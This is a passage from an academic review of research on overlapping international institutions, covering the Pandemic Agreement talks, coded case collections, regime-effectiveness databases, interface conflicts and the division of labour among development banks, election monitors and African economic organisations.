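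Judgements of the Pandemic Agreement's final text differ. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) criticises the lack of binding commitments on access, finance and accountability. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity* is more positive about the production provisions, which are the first in any international agreement to oblige countries to work towards making medical products in more places. Both can be right, because a duty to work towards something is binding but does not demand much. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement* records 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, which suggests broad support, but by then the talks were going on without the United States, as *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) notes.

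Nobody can yet measure compliance with the Pandemic Agreement, because it can't enter into force until governments settle the annex. They missed their target of the May 2026 Assembly and, Health Policy Watch reported, gave themselves another year. In September developing countries demanded binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Americo Zampetti, an EU negotiator, warned that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). On 13 November, WHO gave May 2027 as the new target (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

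*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours looser patent rules, describes the September round. Delegates had still not agreed on which laboratories and databases would take part, or on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. They also had not decided whether to exclude influenza viruses, for which the WHO has had a separate sharing arrangement since 2011. This overlap creates extra work, because negotiators must decide where one scheme stops and the other starts, but the existing arrangement also gives them a working example to copy.

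The delay is weak evidence against regime complexes because the deadlock is within one organisation, the WHO, whose Assembly considers the Regulations, the treaty and the annex. If governments can't agree there on what drug companies must provide in return for a virus sample, merging the WHO with other bodies would not obviously help.

### Health without rules, and rules without a comparison

The donor regressions compare health in countries with few and many donors, but they contain almost nothing about rules. Fernández and Heinzel show who moved a debate, where it went and what happened to the text, but they cannot compare this with what would have happened without overlap. Adding more countries to the regressions would not show how rules affect health, because TRIPS binds nearly all countries and so cannot explain why one does better than another.

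The exceptions to the rule are more useful to researchers. Countries that the UN classes as least developed do not have to apply most of TRIPS until 2034. A country that leaves this group before that date normally loses the exemption, so researchers could compare its medicine prices and treatment rates before and after. They would have to account for rising income, which usually gets a country out of the group and also lets people buy more medicine at any price. The 2022 waiver allows a comparison between products because it covered vaccines but not treatments. However, it came after the worst of the vaccine shortage, so even a well-designed waiver might have had little visible effect.

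Both tests would connect a rule to people's health, which neither body of research has done so far. But they would measure the effect of patent rules, not the effect of having several institutions make them, since a single world patent office could have written the same rules.

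## Coded collections of many cases

Some scholars have turned case histories into data, trying to combine the detail of case studies with the comparisons that regressions allow. They break each history into units of the same kind, answer a fixed list of questions about every unit, and count or compare the answers.

How researchers divide the histories into cases can matter as much as how they code them. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that also warm the planet, which helped the climate treaties, and the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators used its compliance system as a model. But the Montreal Protocol also increased the use of some replacement chemicals that are greenhouse gases. A historian might describe this as one relationship with good and bad sides, while a researcher who counted each influence separately would record three cases, two helpful and one harmful.

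### Counting 163 influences

Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, count each influence separately. In each case, a source institution affects the rules or effectiveness of a target institution through one of four pathways.

| Pathway | How one institution affects another | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Members of the target learn from the source | Kyoto's negotiators borrowed from the Montreal Protocol |
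| Commitments | States bound by the source's rules negotiate differently in the target | WTO rules make it harder to put trade sanctions into environmental treaties |
| Behaviour | People respond to the source in ways that affect the target's work | Climate incentives encourage tree plantations that displace natural forest |
| Physical effects | A change in what the source governs alters what the target governs | Protecting cod reduces the number of herring, which cod eat |

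An influence is synergy if it supports the target's aims and disruption if it undermines them. Gehring and Oberthür evaluated 163 cases related to the environment that they had gathered for a 2006 book. According to the Ecologic Institute, six of the book's ten case studies start from an international institution and four from a European Union law.

More than half of the 163 cases led to synergy. About a quarter led to clear disruption, mostly as an unintended side effect. In about 30 per cent of cases, the institutions accepted a benefit without acting to increase it, even where they could have gained more.

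Earlier studies were more pessimistic. Gehring and Oberthür attribute this to case selection, because scholars had picked politically prominent cases, which tend to be conflicts. People also react more strongly to losses than to gains, and those who lose from an interaction complain about it. Gehring and Oberthür therefore think campaigners for a World Environment Organization overestimated how much conflict there was to fix.

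Their theory also predicts when overlap should do harm. Institutions with different objectives are more likely to interfere with each other, as the WTO and environmental treaties sometimes do. Institutions with the same objectives should usually help each other, even if they have different members or powers. For example, governments around the North Sea agreed on pollution controls at political conferences, then accepted the same obligations as binding law under a regional treaty. If this is right, the share of synergy in any collection depends on how many of its pairs of institutions share objectives, and a collection centred on environmental institutions probably has many such pairs.

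### Influences that are hard to see

A case could enter the collection only if a researcher noticed that one institution had affected another, and some harmful effects are hard to notice. If WTO rules discourage a government from proposing a trade sanction in a treaty, there may be no record of that effect, whereas a clause that negotiators borrowed appears in the treaty. Suppose there are 100 helpful and 100 harmful influences, and researchers find 80 of the helpful ones but only 30 of the harmful ones. They would report 73 per cent synergy when the true figure was 50 per cent.

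The bias might instead favor disruption. Gehring and Oberthür argue that losers complain and winners keep quiet, which should make disruption easier to find than synergy. They counted at least 82 synergies and about 40 disruptions. Even if they missed no synergies, the true numbers could be equal only if they missed at least as many disruptions as they found. An oversight that large is possible but seems unlikely.

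Two other problems are harder to dismiss. First, the collection leaves out simple duplication. If two organisations hold separate meetings on the same subject and neither affects the other's rules or results, the collection records no interaction, although ministries must pay for both sets of meetings. The pessimists' complaint about expense therefore goes mostly untested.

The other is that every case counts equally, whatever its size. If 60 synergies each did one unit of good and 25 disruptions each did three units of harm, synergy would be far more common but the net effect would be negative. Weighting the real cases would not necessarily favour the pessimists, however, because one large synergy could outweigh many minor disruptions. Young, for example, judges in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) that the ozone regime had done more to reduce greenhouse gas emissions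 than the climate regime.

Some of the synergy may also have been assumed rather than observed. When members of an institution voluntarily copy a rule, Gehring and Oberthür expect the institution to become more effective because the members must have thought the rule useful, but negotiators can misjudge how useful a rule will be.

Young's review also concludes that interplay between regimes is as likely to help as to interfere, but this is probably not independent confirmation. Gehring and Oberthür knew of no other study of interactions on a comparable scale in 2008, so Young presumably relied heavily on theirs.

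### Two databases of single regimes

Overlap is one of many things that could make a regime succeed or fail. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two databases that cover some of the others, such as the difficulty of the problem and the distribution of power.

The Oslo-Seattle database covers 14 regimes, two of which are not environmental. It divides them into components and periods to get 44 cases, 37 of them usable for studying effectiveness. The International Regimes Database similarly divides 23 regimes into 92 elements. Two experts coded 80 of these elements and one expert coded the other 12. Each expert's answers count separately, which gives 172 observations. This is enough for statistical analysis, but most elements are counted twice, so the evidence is thinner than the number suggests.

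Experts for the Oslo-Seattle database compared each regime's outcome with what would have happened without the regime and with the best achievable outcome, much as Helm and Sprinz did for air pollution. For the International Regimes Database, experts recorded whether a problem had improved and separately judged how much the regime had contributed.

Young's review gives a baseline for how often single regimes work. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes changed behaviour in half of the cases and played a significant role in solving the problem in 35 per cent. In the International Regimes Database, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem had improved. The 52 per cent figure is higher partly because it excludes problems that did not improve. If 60 out of 100 problems had improved, for example, regimes would have had that much influence in about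 31 of the 100.

In the Oslo-Seattle data, success depended heavily on the type of problem. The chance of a significant or major improvement in behaviour was 95 per cent when a regime had a high capacity to solve problems and dealt with a well-understood problem on which states' interests did not clash badly. It was about 11 per cent when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem and a severe clash of interests. Researchers who ignored these factors could easily mistake their effect for an effect of overlap between regimes.

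States that press for stronger action, which Breitmeier and colleagues call "pushers", need power mainly when states' interests clash. Regimes in the Oslo-Seattle data did better when pushers were more powerful, but the first correlations in the other database were in the opposite direction. Separating the cases by how far states' interests clashed removed much of the contradiction. The correlation between pushers' power and a regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where states largely agreed.

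Regimes with high compliance tended to contribute less to solving the problem, and so did regimes with legally binding rules. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments may be more reluctant to bind themselves when the rules are demanding, though they find only weak support for this explanation in their data. The compliance finding is another reason not to treat compliance as a measure of impact.

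### Combinations of conditions

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, looks for combinations of conditions that lead to a result, whereas regression usually estimates how much each variable matters while holding the others constant. In its simplest version, a researcher codes each condition as yes or no and puts cases with the same combination in the same row of a "truth table". The figures in this example are invented.

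| Problem well understood | Majority voting | Pushers stronger | Regimes | Effective regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 5 | 0 |

Every regime in the top two rows is effective. Those rows differ only in the voting rule, so the researcher can ignore it and conclude that understanding the problem and having strong pushers are together sufficient for success. Understanding alone is not sufficient, because two of the three regimes in the third row failed. But it may be necessary, because no regime succeeded without it. Three of the eight possible combinations of conditions have no cases, so the table provides no evidence about them.

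Breitmeier and colleagues ran this analysis on both databases. Across all the Oslo-Seattle cases, one route to changed behaviour combined a good understanding of the problem, majority voting and powerful pushers. Good understanding appeared in all but one of the Oslo-Seattle routes to high effectiveness and in every such route in the International Regimes Database. It did not guarantee success, and several routes to failure did not involve poor understanding. Voting rules and power gave more mixed results in the International Regimes Database, which has a larger share of problems without a severe clash of interests.

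The method is sensitive to where researchers draw the line between yes and no. In the invented table, if one of the seven regimes in the top two rows were counted as ineffective, understanding and power would no longer be sufficient. Some of the real results are fragile too, because the Oslo-Seattle data contain only 12 usable cases without a severe clash of interests, and for these Breitmeier and colleagues accepted routes that rested on a single case. Coders who know that a regime succeeded may also be more likely to say that its members understood the problem.

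None of the models in the study includes overlap with other institutions. They include the depth and density of rules, and regimes with deep and dense rules achieved more, but this variable describes the rules within one regime. Those rules could be dense or loose however many other institutions govern the same issue. Ward complained in 2006 that researchers studied regimes one at a time, and this study has the same limitation.

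Leaving out overlap could also distort the other results. The analysis treats the ozone and climate regimes as separate cases, although one borrowed from the other. Hollway's warning about dependence applies here, because a success in one row of a truth table may have contributed to a success in another.

The models also could not explain why regimes become less effective. They correctly predicted 55 to 82 per cent of increases in effectiveness within regimes, depending on the database and the measure. But they missed every actual decline, and all their predictions of decline were wrong. Competition from another institution might account for some of the missed declines. Researchers could test this by adding heavy overlap with other regimes to the truth table as a condition, perhaps using a score like Haftel and Lenz's, and checking whether it appears in the routes to success or to failure.

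### When overlap becomes open conflict

*Managing regime complexity* (Fuß, Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues, 2021) starts from disputes instead of institutions. Its unit of analysis is the interface conflict, in which at least two actors take incompatible positions on which of two rules from different institutions should prevail. An overlap between institutions does not count if only outsiders see a conflict. For example, many commentators saw the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a rival to the World Bank, but the governments concerned seem to have treated the two as complementary.

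The dispute over genetically modified food does count. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Union had broken WTO law by testing such products before letting them into its market. The Union relied on the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty that allows precaution when the science is uncertain. The complainants won at the WTO in 2006, and the two sides then made a political deal in which the Union kept some restrictions and promised not to add more. Coders recorded the handling of the dispute as cooperative because both sides had followed the WTO's procedure, but recorded its long-term effect as fragmentation because they made the final deal outside formal institutions.

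The data set contains 78 conflicts that began between 1970 and 2018. Five specialised research projects on subjects such as internet governance and military intervention in Africa supplied 37 of them. A sixth project found the other 41 by reviewing 67 articles on overlapping institutions and conflicting laws. For each conflict, experts coded whether someone had created the underlying overlap on purpose, whether the parties handled the conflict cooperatively, and whether the international order became more integrated or more fragmented as a result. The sixth project's team members coded five of the conflicts twice and agreed on 84 per cent of the answers.

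| Conflicts | Number | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap arose unintentionally | 37 | Cooperative in the last phase | 89% |
| Overlap created on purpose | 41 | Cooperative in the last phase | 63% |
| Cooperative in the last phase | 58 | More integration | 78% |
| Not cooperative in the last phase | 19 | More integration | 5% |

The lower two rows omit one conflict whose long-term effect the coders could not judge. Fuß and colleagues conclude that predictions of global disorder fit fewer cases than pessimists often assume. Even when the overlap was deliberate, most conflicts ended in cooperation.

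The measures of cooperation and integration partly overlap, which makes the link between them less impressive. A conflict could count as integrating if it led to an established procedure for handling such disputes, and as fragmenting if a cooperative procedure broke down. A conflict whose parties refused to cooperate was therefore unlikely to be coded as integrating.

Intention is also hard to code. As a rule of thumb, coders treated an overlap as deliberate if the newer rule came from the same policy field as the older one. They treated it as unintended if the rules had developed in separate fields, unless one openly referred to the other from the start. A conflict between an Ecuadorian indigenous community's land rights and investment rules that protected oil companies therefore counted as unintended. The difference between 89 and 63 per cent may thus partly reflect whether the rules came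 from the same field. Two bodies that do the same job might find it harder to compromise than two that do different jobs, whatever their founders intended.

The data also bear on Drezner's argument that complexity makes cooperation a contest of power. In 51 conflicts, the coders could identify both the strongest party and a side that clearly gained more. The result favoured the strongest party in only 21 of them. The United States was the strongest party in 18 and got the better result in nine. Support from courts or similar bodies was a more reliable sign of success than being the strongest party. These results count against Drezner's argument, but powerful states may often get their way before anyone dares to object, so those cases would never become open conflicts.

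The same selection problem affects the whole data set. Nobody knows how many overlaps never lead to a dispute, so the data cannot show how often overlap causes trouble. Many of the conflicts also come from the academic literature that Gehring and Oberthür consider biased towards prominent disputes. One of the specialised projects looked only at disputes before courts and similar bodies, where the parties are more likely to follow a procedure and so count as cooperative. Fuß and colleagues argue that the different search methods help to balance each other, but warn users that biases may remain. Zürn, Kreuder-Sonnen and Fuß have since revised the data in *Interface Conflicts 2.0*.

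### Why actors start conflicts

In 2025, Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues published a conflict model meant to explain why some of these disputes strengthen the international order and others weaken it. They distinguish two types of conflict by the actors' motives.

A non-instrumental conflict is a side effect of institutions developing in different directions. It arises when two institutions have incompatible ways of responding to a new event or issue. Neither is necessarily trying to weaken the other, so they are likely to cooperate, and the rules they work out should make the order more integrated.

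In an instrumental conflict, a party sets one rule against another to gain a political advantage, using the overlap to attack an existing institution. Compromise would defeat that purpose, so the parties are less likely to cooperate and the order is more likely to fragment. This resembles the strategic inconsistency that Raustiala and Victor described in the rules on plant genes.

Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues tested the model with cluster analyses of 77 interface conflicts. Cluster analysis groups cases by how similar they are across many features. Suppose researchers code three conflicts on four yes-or-no questions. If the first two differ on only one question, and the third differs from the first on all four, a simple analysis would group the first two and leave the third apart. Researchers do not have to decide in advance which features cause which.

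Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues found "benign", "malign" and "hybrid" clusters. The benign and malign clusters fit the idea that motives, handling and effects tend to go together. The hybrid cluster suggests that a fair number of conflicts do not fit either pattern neatly, which is a problem for predictions based on motive alone. Clusters also cannot show the order of events. An actor might begin with a narrow disagreement, meet a hostile response and only then start to attack the other institution, in which case the handling would have shaped the motive. The researchers therefore also traced this order in case studies for each cluster.

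Tracing a sequence of events tests causation better than clustering does, but it may not separate the effect of a conflict from that of the disagreement that led to it. Governments with opposed interests are more likely both to create a rival rule and to refuse a compromise, so political alignment, which is central to Schmidtke and Hofmann's comparison of 15 cases, could explain much of the pattern.

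A more fragmented order can still produce better results. Countries created the International Renewable Energy Agency to challenge the older International Energy Agency's focus on fossil fuels, and Fuß and colleagues code the conflict between the two agencies as deliberate. If the newer agency helped countries build wind farms sooner, it did some good whether or not the two ever agreed on who should lead.

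## Whether institutions come to divide the work over time

Two institutions that clash in one decade may stop clashing in the next because they have taken up different tasks. Collections of disputes tend to miss this because they cover how each conflict ended more fully than what the institutions did afterwards. In 2014 Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued that overlapping institutions tend to specialise, even when nobody plans it. If they are right, much of the trouble that pessimists describe is temporary, and studies of young regime complexes will overstate the harm from overlap.

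### Specialisation without a planner

Gehring and Faude's argument starts with governments that belong to two competing institutions. Such a government joined each institution for a reason and wants both to work, though it can also choose whichever forum is friendlier, as much of the literature assumes it will. If one treaty obliges it to admit a product and another allows it to refuse, it can face a legal complaint under the first for relying on the second. They call this a nested game, meaning that the government's best move inside one institution depends on how that move affects its interests in the other.

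Suppose one group of governments wants a trade body to take the lead on a subject and another group wants an environmental body to do so. Each group would rather let the other's choice lead than have the conflict continue. Both therefore have reason to support small changes that reduce the conflict, such as narrowing one treaty's scope or having it borrow a standard from the other. Each change alters what makes sense for the members of the other body, who then make changes of their own. After several rounds the two bodies do different things, although nobody planned the division.

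Gehring and Faude expect the form of the settlement to depend on the relative power of the two institutions' supporters. They expect elaborate arrangements when the two groups are about equally strong, with both institutions continuing to govern the subject together rather than simply dividing it between them.

The argument's weak point is the value it assigns to conflict. A government that uses a lax rule as cover for ignoring a strict one might value the conflict at 6. It would then accept its own side's settlement but refuse the other's. Even governments that value conflict at only 2 may each wait for the other to give way, and the argument sets no limit on how long.

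### Genetically modified crops, 1995 to 2006

Gehring and Faude tested the argument on medicine patents and on trade in genetically modified crops, both subjects on which governments disagreed sharply.

The WTO came first. When it opened in 1995, its rules included an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. A member could restrict imports to protect health, but it had to base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence was insufficient, it could impose a provisional restriction while it looked for more.

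In 1996 members of the Biodiversity Convention began negotiating a separate treaty on genetically modified organisms. European and many developing countries wanted to be able to refuse imports while the science was uncertain. The main crop exporters, including the United States, wanted WTO rules to prevail. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999.

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000. It requires exporters to get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of seeds or other living organisms meant for release into the environment. Bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure. The importing country must carry out a risk assessment, much as WTO law requires, but it may refuse a shipment when the evidence is uncertain. The drafters wrote in the preamble that the Protocol does not change rights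 under existing agreements, but also that it is not subordinate to them.

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought their WTO case against the European Union in May 2003, and the Protocol came into force that September. In its 2006 ruling, the panel objected mainly to Europe's delays in approving products and to national bans imposed without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also held that it did not have to take the Protocol into account, because none of the three complainants had joined it.

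Oberthür and Gehring, in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, conclude that the WTO gained an advantage by structuring the field first, and that the Protocol made surprisingly strong use of the room that remained. The result is arguably a division of labour, in which the WTO judges whether a trade restriction is justified and the Protocol sets out how a country should assess a new organism and decide whether to admit it.

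But the mechanism cannot easily explain the behaviour of the three complainants. Although they had influenced the text during the negotiations, they belonged to only one of the two institutions, so they did not have to follow both sets of rules. The mechanism better explains the behaviour of the Europeans, who were bound by both treaties.

Zelli, Gupta and van Asselt (2013), in *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads*, instead use the same pair of institutions to illustrate the dominance of liberal environmentalism, roughly the view that environmental protection should be compatible with free trade. They add that people also constantly challenge this view within regime complexes. If negotiators fitted the Protocol to WTO law because the WTO could authorise sanctions and the Protocol could not, hierarchy explains the outcome as much as specialisation does. Both of Gehring and Faude's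 cases involve the WTO, so they do not show whether institutions would specialise where none of them has a strong court.

### Why it matters whether institutions are interchangeable

Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom*, models a regime complex as a market in which states are the customers. Every state has a policy that it would choose if left alone. Each institution sets a minimum standard and rewards the states that meet it, perhaps with a loan or with a certificate that an election was fair. A state that already meets the standard collects the reward for nothing. Any other state has to raise its policy, and its gain is:

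Gain = reward − (standard − preferred policy)

States choose the institution that offers the largest gain, or none if every gain would be negative.

In an invented example, ten states prefer policy levels of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, where a higher number is stricter. At first, one institution has a standard of 60 and offers a reward of 30 for meeting it. The states at 35, 45 and 55 raise their policies to 60 because the reward is greater than the 25, 15 and 5 points they have to move. The state at 25 would have to move 35 points for the same reward, so it does nothing. Governments then create two more institutions, with standards of 20 and 80.

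| Institutions | Reward at 20 | Reward at 60 | Reward at 80 | States that change policy | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 30 | – | 3 | 45 |
| Three, equal rewards | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Three, rewards rise with strictness | 12 | 30 | 48 | 5 | 45 |
| Three, rewards rise steeply | 6 | 30 | 54 | 6 | 130 |

With equal rewards, no state makes the effort to reach 60 any more. The states at 35, 45 and 55 already satisfy the lenient institution, so they return to the policies they prefer, and only the states at 5 and 15 make an effort. When stricter institutions offer larger rewards, some states find it worthwhile to meet a higher standard. The three rewards add up to 90 in each of the last three rows, so the better results do not come from a larger total. Pratt makes the comparison in the same way.

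The third row shows a problem with the 2018 version. Pratt defines success as the total change in policy, but the formulas behind the main results count the states that change their policy by any amount. In that row, five states change under the complex and three under the single institution, so the complex scores higher even though the total change is the same.

Pratt calls this pattern vertical differentiation. It differs from the functional differentiation that Henning and Pratt describe because the three institutions in the example could all do the same job with different degrees of strictness. The model therefore supports a division of labour only indirectly. Institutions with separate tasks cannot undercut each other, so the slide in the second row would not occur. The gains in the lower rows come from competition between strict and lenient providers of the same service.

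### Election monitors and development banks

Pratt chose two subjects, development lending and election monitoring, that ought to behave differently. A $20 million loan pays for the same project whichever development bank grants it, so borrowers have good reason to choose the bank with the easiest conditions. An election monitor's certificate, however, is more valuable if the monitor has a reputation for being strict. The Southern African Development Community drew criticism for calling Zimbabwe's 2013 election "free and peaceful" despite widespread evidence of misconduct, which presumably made its approval less useful to the next government that wanted it.

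For each year, Pratt counted the monitors a state could have invited and the development banks it belonged to. The study then compared states that had just gained an option with states that had gained none but had similar economies and the same recent history. This method compares how much each group changed, so the two groups can start from different levels.

The election data cover 1980 to 2015 and score each country from 1 to 8 on how regular, competitive and open its process for choosing leaders is. A new monitor was associated with a statistically significant rise of 0.24 points. The data on banks cover the poorer half of countries from 1996 to 2015 and rate how well each country's economic policies and regulations support private business, on an index from −2.65 to 2.26. A new bank was associated with a rise of 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. On a common scale, the effect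 of new monitors was seven times as large as that of new banks, but it was still small. An increase of one standard deviation in monitoring options was associated with elections that were 0.07 standard deviations better.

The contrast fits the model, but Pratt expected either no effect or a negative one for banks, so nearly any result there would have fit. The election result is more informative but has a problem with timing. Pratt's earlier paper, *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (2015), lists ten international organisations that monitor elections, half of which began doing so in 1989 or 1990. Communist governments were then falling in Europe, and one-party rule was beginning to end in parts of Africa. These upheavals could have brought a country both better elections and new monitors. Controls for each year remove worldwide changes but not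 regional ones, and the matching did not consider whether a country was already becoming more democratic.

A comparison of two subjects also cannot isolate the effect of differentiation, because elections and economic regulation differ in many other ways. Pratt inferred differentiation from the nature of each subject and did not measure it. The published version, Pratt (2023), *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes*, keeps election observation but replaces development banks with forest carbon offsets, which are credits that polluters buy to pay for protecting or planting trees.

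### Who writes about what in counterterrorism

Pratt's 2015 paper comes closer to measuring division of labour itself. It uses more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that deal with election monitoring, terrorism and intellectual property. Pratt scored every mention of one organisation in another's documents, from 1 for a passing reference to 5 for accepting the other's authority or settling whose rules apply. A statement by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) that its members were carrying out UN Security Council resolutions on terrorism scored 5. A clause in a 2005 Council of Europe convention similarly settles whose rules apply by having European Union members use EU rules in their dealings with each other.

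Organisations coordinated more when they had many members in common. Pairs with above-average overlap scored 1.03 on a scale that runs to 5, compared with 0.20 for the rest. Both scores are low, but they include many documents that had no particular reason to mention the other body. Coordination was also greater when the two organisations' members voted alike in the UN General Assembly, and when the complex contained one very large organisation that the others could follow.

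Pratt measured the division of labour using only the 677 documents on terrorism, from 1999 to 2013. A statistical program sorted their vocabulary into ten topics, eight of which corresponded to policy tasks such as stopping terrorist finance or making terrorist acts a crime. Pratt counted two organisations as dividing the work if their documents concentrated on different topics. In 2009 the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) covered much the same mix of topics. By 2011 the European Union wrote more about terrorist finance, while the OSCE had moved towards nuclear and aviation security.

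Two years is a short time for institutions to divide the work, perhaps too short. Seventeen organisations produced the 677 documents, or about three per organisation a year. One long manual on airport security could therefore make an organisation look like a specialist, and the next year's manual could undo that impression. Counting documents also measures only output. In 2011 and early 2012, while the work of the Union and the OSCE was apparently diverging, APEC and the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security forum, independently ran workshops in the region on preventing cyberterrorism.

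Across all the pairs, organisations with more members in common divided the work more, as Gehring and Faude would expect, but the effect was small. Organisations with strong bureaucracies coordinated their rules more than others but divided the work less. Pratt suggests that large secretariats have the staff to maintain relations with other bodies, but that their routines are hard to change and their officials are reluctant to give up responsibilities. If this is right, the organisations with the most resources are also the least likely to stop duplicating others' work.

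Pratt later used the same documents to show that organisations are more likely to write rules on separate sub-issues when they defer to each other. Organisations with weaker members tended to defer to organisations with stronger members. Hierarchy and division of labour may therefore often develop together, which would make their effects hard to separate.

### Unequal authority in Africa

Fifteen years of documents cover only a small part of most organisations' histories. In *How Organizational Overlap Shapes Delegation*, Lenz, Eran and colleagues followed 24 African economic organisations from 1970 to 2020, as the number in existence rose from nine to nineteen. For each year, they scored from 0 to 1 how much authority member states had delegated to independent bodies such as a secretariat. They measured overlap with the directed version of Haftel and Lenz's score.

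They expected overlap to limit delegation for two reasons. First, governments that meet in several organisations learn a lot about each other, so they have less need for a powerful secretariat to monitor who is keeping promises. Kenya and Uganda, for instance, meet in at least four. Second, governments with several organisations to choose from are less committed to any one of them.

Organisations with more overlap did have less authority. Going from the lowest overlap in the sample to the highest lowered delegation by about 0.05. That sounds minor, but the model also includes the previous year's delegation, so 0.05 is only the effect in the first year. If the higher overlap lasted, the estimates would imply an eventual fall of:

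0.048 ÷ (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.39

About half of this would occur within five or six years. The average organisation scored only about 0.24 in 2005, so the estimate cannot hold for the largest differences in overlap. But it suggests that the effects of overlap build up slowly and that a study of one or two years would miss most of them.

In the working paper, pairs of organisations with more overlap also had more unequal authority. All members of the Central African Economic and Monetary Community also belong to the larger Economic Community of Central African States, and the two overlap more than any other pair. The smaller body's authority score rose to 0.47 in the 2010s, while the larger one's stayed at 0.06 throughout. In West Africa, the larger body, ECOWAS, gained authority and reached 0.62, while the Mano River Union, a small group within it, remained at 0.06 for almost five decades.

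The published version, *IO Overlap and the Allocation of Delegation* (2026), is more cautious about this second finding. It still strongly supports the idea that overlap limits delegation, but describes the evidence that overlapping pairs diverge as "more limited". The Central African pair may therefore be a striking case of divergence that happens only occasionally.

A large gap in delegated authority between two organisations would not prove that they divide the work. The gap could arise because one negotiates tariffs while the other builds roads, or because one does nearly everything while the other holds an annual summit. Only the first case is specialisation, though the second might still be better than having two active organisations with conflicting rules.

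### Similar designs and different jobs

Reinsberg and Westerwinter found in 2023 that overlap makes organisations more alike, which seems to contradict the idea of specialisation. They compared each new intergovernmental organisation with all existing ones, using the same 534 organisations as Reinsberg's later study of survival. They recorded which of five features each organisation had: a secretariat, a monitoring system, a way to enforce rules, a procedure for disputes and written voting rules. They then examined how similarity in these features related to overlap in members, policy areas and tasks.

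New organisations resembled the older ones they overlapped with. Moving from no overlap to complete overlap raised the similarity of their designs by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average pair scored 0.67. A more typical difference in overlap had a tiny effect. The resemblance was stronger when the older organisation still existed, presumably because its design seemed to have worked. Similar tasks and policy areas also mattered more to the resemblance than shared members did. Designers seem to copy a body that does a comparable job, whether or not they belong to it.

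Institutions with similar designs can do different work. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency and the International Fund for Agricultural Development share four of the five features and score 0.89 for similarity, but the first insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation, while the second finances projects for poor farmers.

Reinsberg and Westerwinter recorded designs at founding, so their data show that new organisations copy old ones, but not whether existing organisations become more alike. An organisation could begin as a copy and specialise later. Copying might make specialising harder, however, if the copied design includes a strong bureaucracy, which was associated with less division of labour in Pratt's data.

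Their figures also include weak evidence that organisations specialise when they are founded. The average overlap between new organisations and existing ones fell quickly from 1945 to the mid-1960s, then levelled off, and fell again after 2005. Haftel and Lenz found rising overlap because they followed established organisations over time. Both trends can be real, since governments may found new bodies in areas with few existing ones while the big, older organisations take on new tasks that overlap with each other's work.

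### Pooling money instead of dividing tasks

Overlapping organisations can also work together on the same task. In co-financing, two or more lenders pay for one project and often share staff. Clark (2021) finds in *Pool or Duel* that organisations are more likely to pool resources when their leading members are geopolitically aligned. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would be a likely pair, for example, because their leading members, the United States and Japan, are aligned. Clark's interviews suggest that officials often arrange these deals with considerable freedom from governments but design them to be acceptable to the main shareholders.

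Clark developed the argument in a book, *Cooperative Complexity*. Schmidtke (2025), in *Review*, notes that earlier work mostly asked how states choose among lenders, while Clark asks how the lenders deal with each other. The book's data run from 1945 to 2018. Nearly all pairs of lenders with overlapping members and tasks have co-financed at least once, and such deals became much more common from the mid-2000s.

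One motive for dividing the work is to stop borrowers from playing lenders off against each other. In February 2000 Indonesia accepted an IMF loan with 27 conditions. In March it became a founding member of the Chiang Mai Initiative, an Asian arrangement for emergency lending that looked like a possible alternative to the IMF. By September the IMF had cut the conditions to 17. Clark treats the new option as a source of bargaining power for Indonesia, and the looser terms fit the race to the bottom that Pratt's model predicts when lenders are interchangeable. This is a single case, and the cut could have had other causes. The Initiative also made no loans in several later crises, but the IMF could not have known in 2000 that this would happen.

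Clark's finding about alignment appears to conflict with that of Gehring and Faude, who found a division of labour even in cases chosen because governments had sharply opposed interests. The two findings may concern different bargains. Lenders that pool money must agree on one set of conditions, which is difficult if their main shareholders are rivals. Institutions that divide a subject can keep disagreeing, because each side keeps its own body. Rivalry could therefore make pooling rarer and specialisation more attractive, if the rivals want to avoid an open clash.

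Pooling does not necessarily benefit the projects. Clark argues that staff from different organisations bring different habits, may leave the work to one another and seldom stay long enough to learn to cooperate. According to the book's evidence, cooperation benefits lenders and their main shareholders politically but is sometimes economically inefficient. Giving each institution a separate task could also weaken performance. Clark argues that competition can improve performance because lenders work harder to keep their borrowers, and an institution with a task all to itself would lose that incentive.

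### How common and how lasting specialisation is

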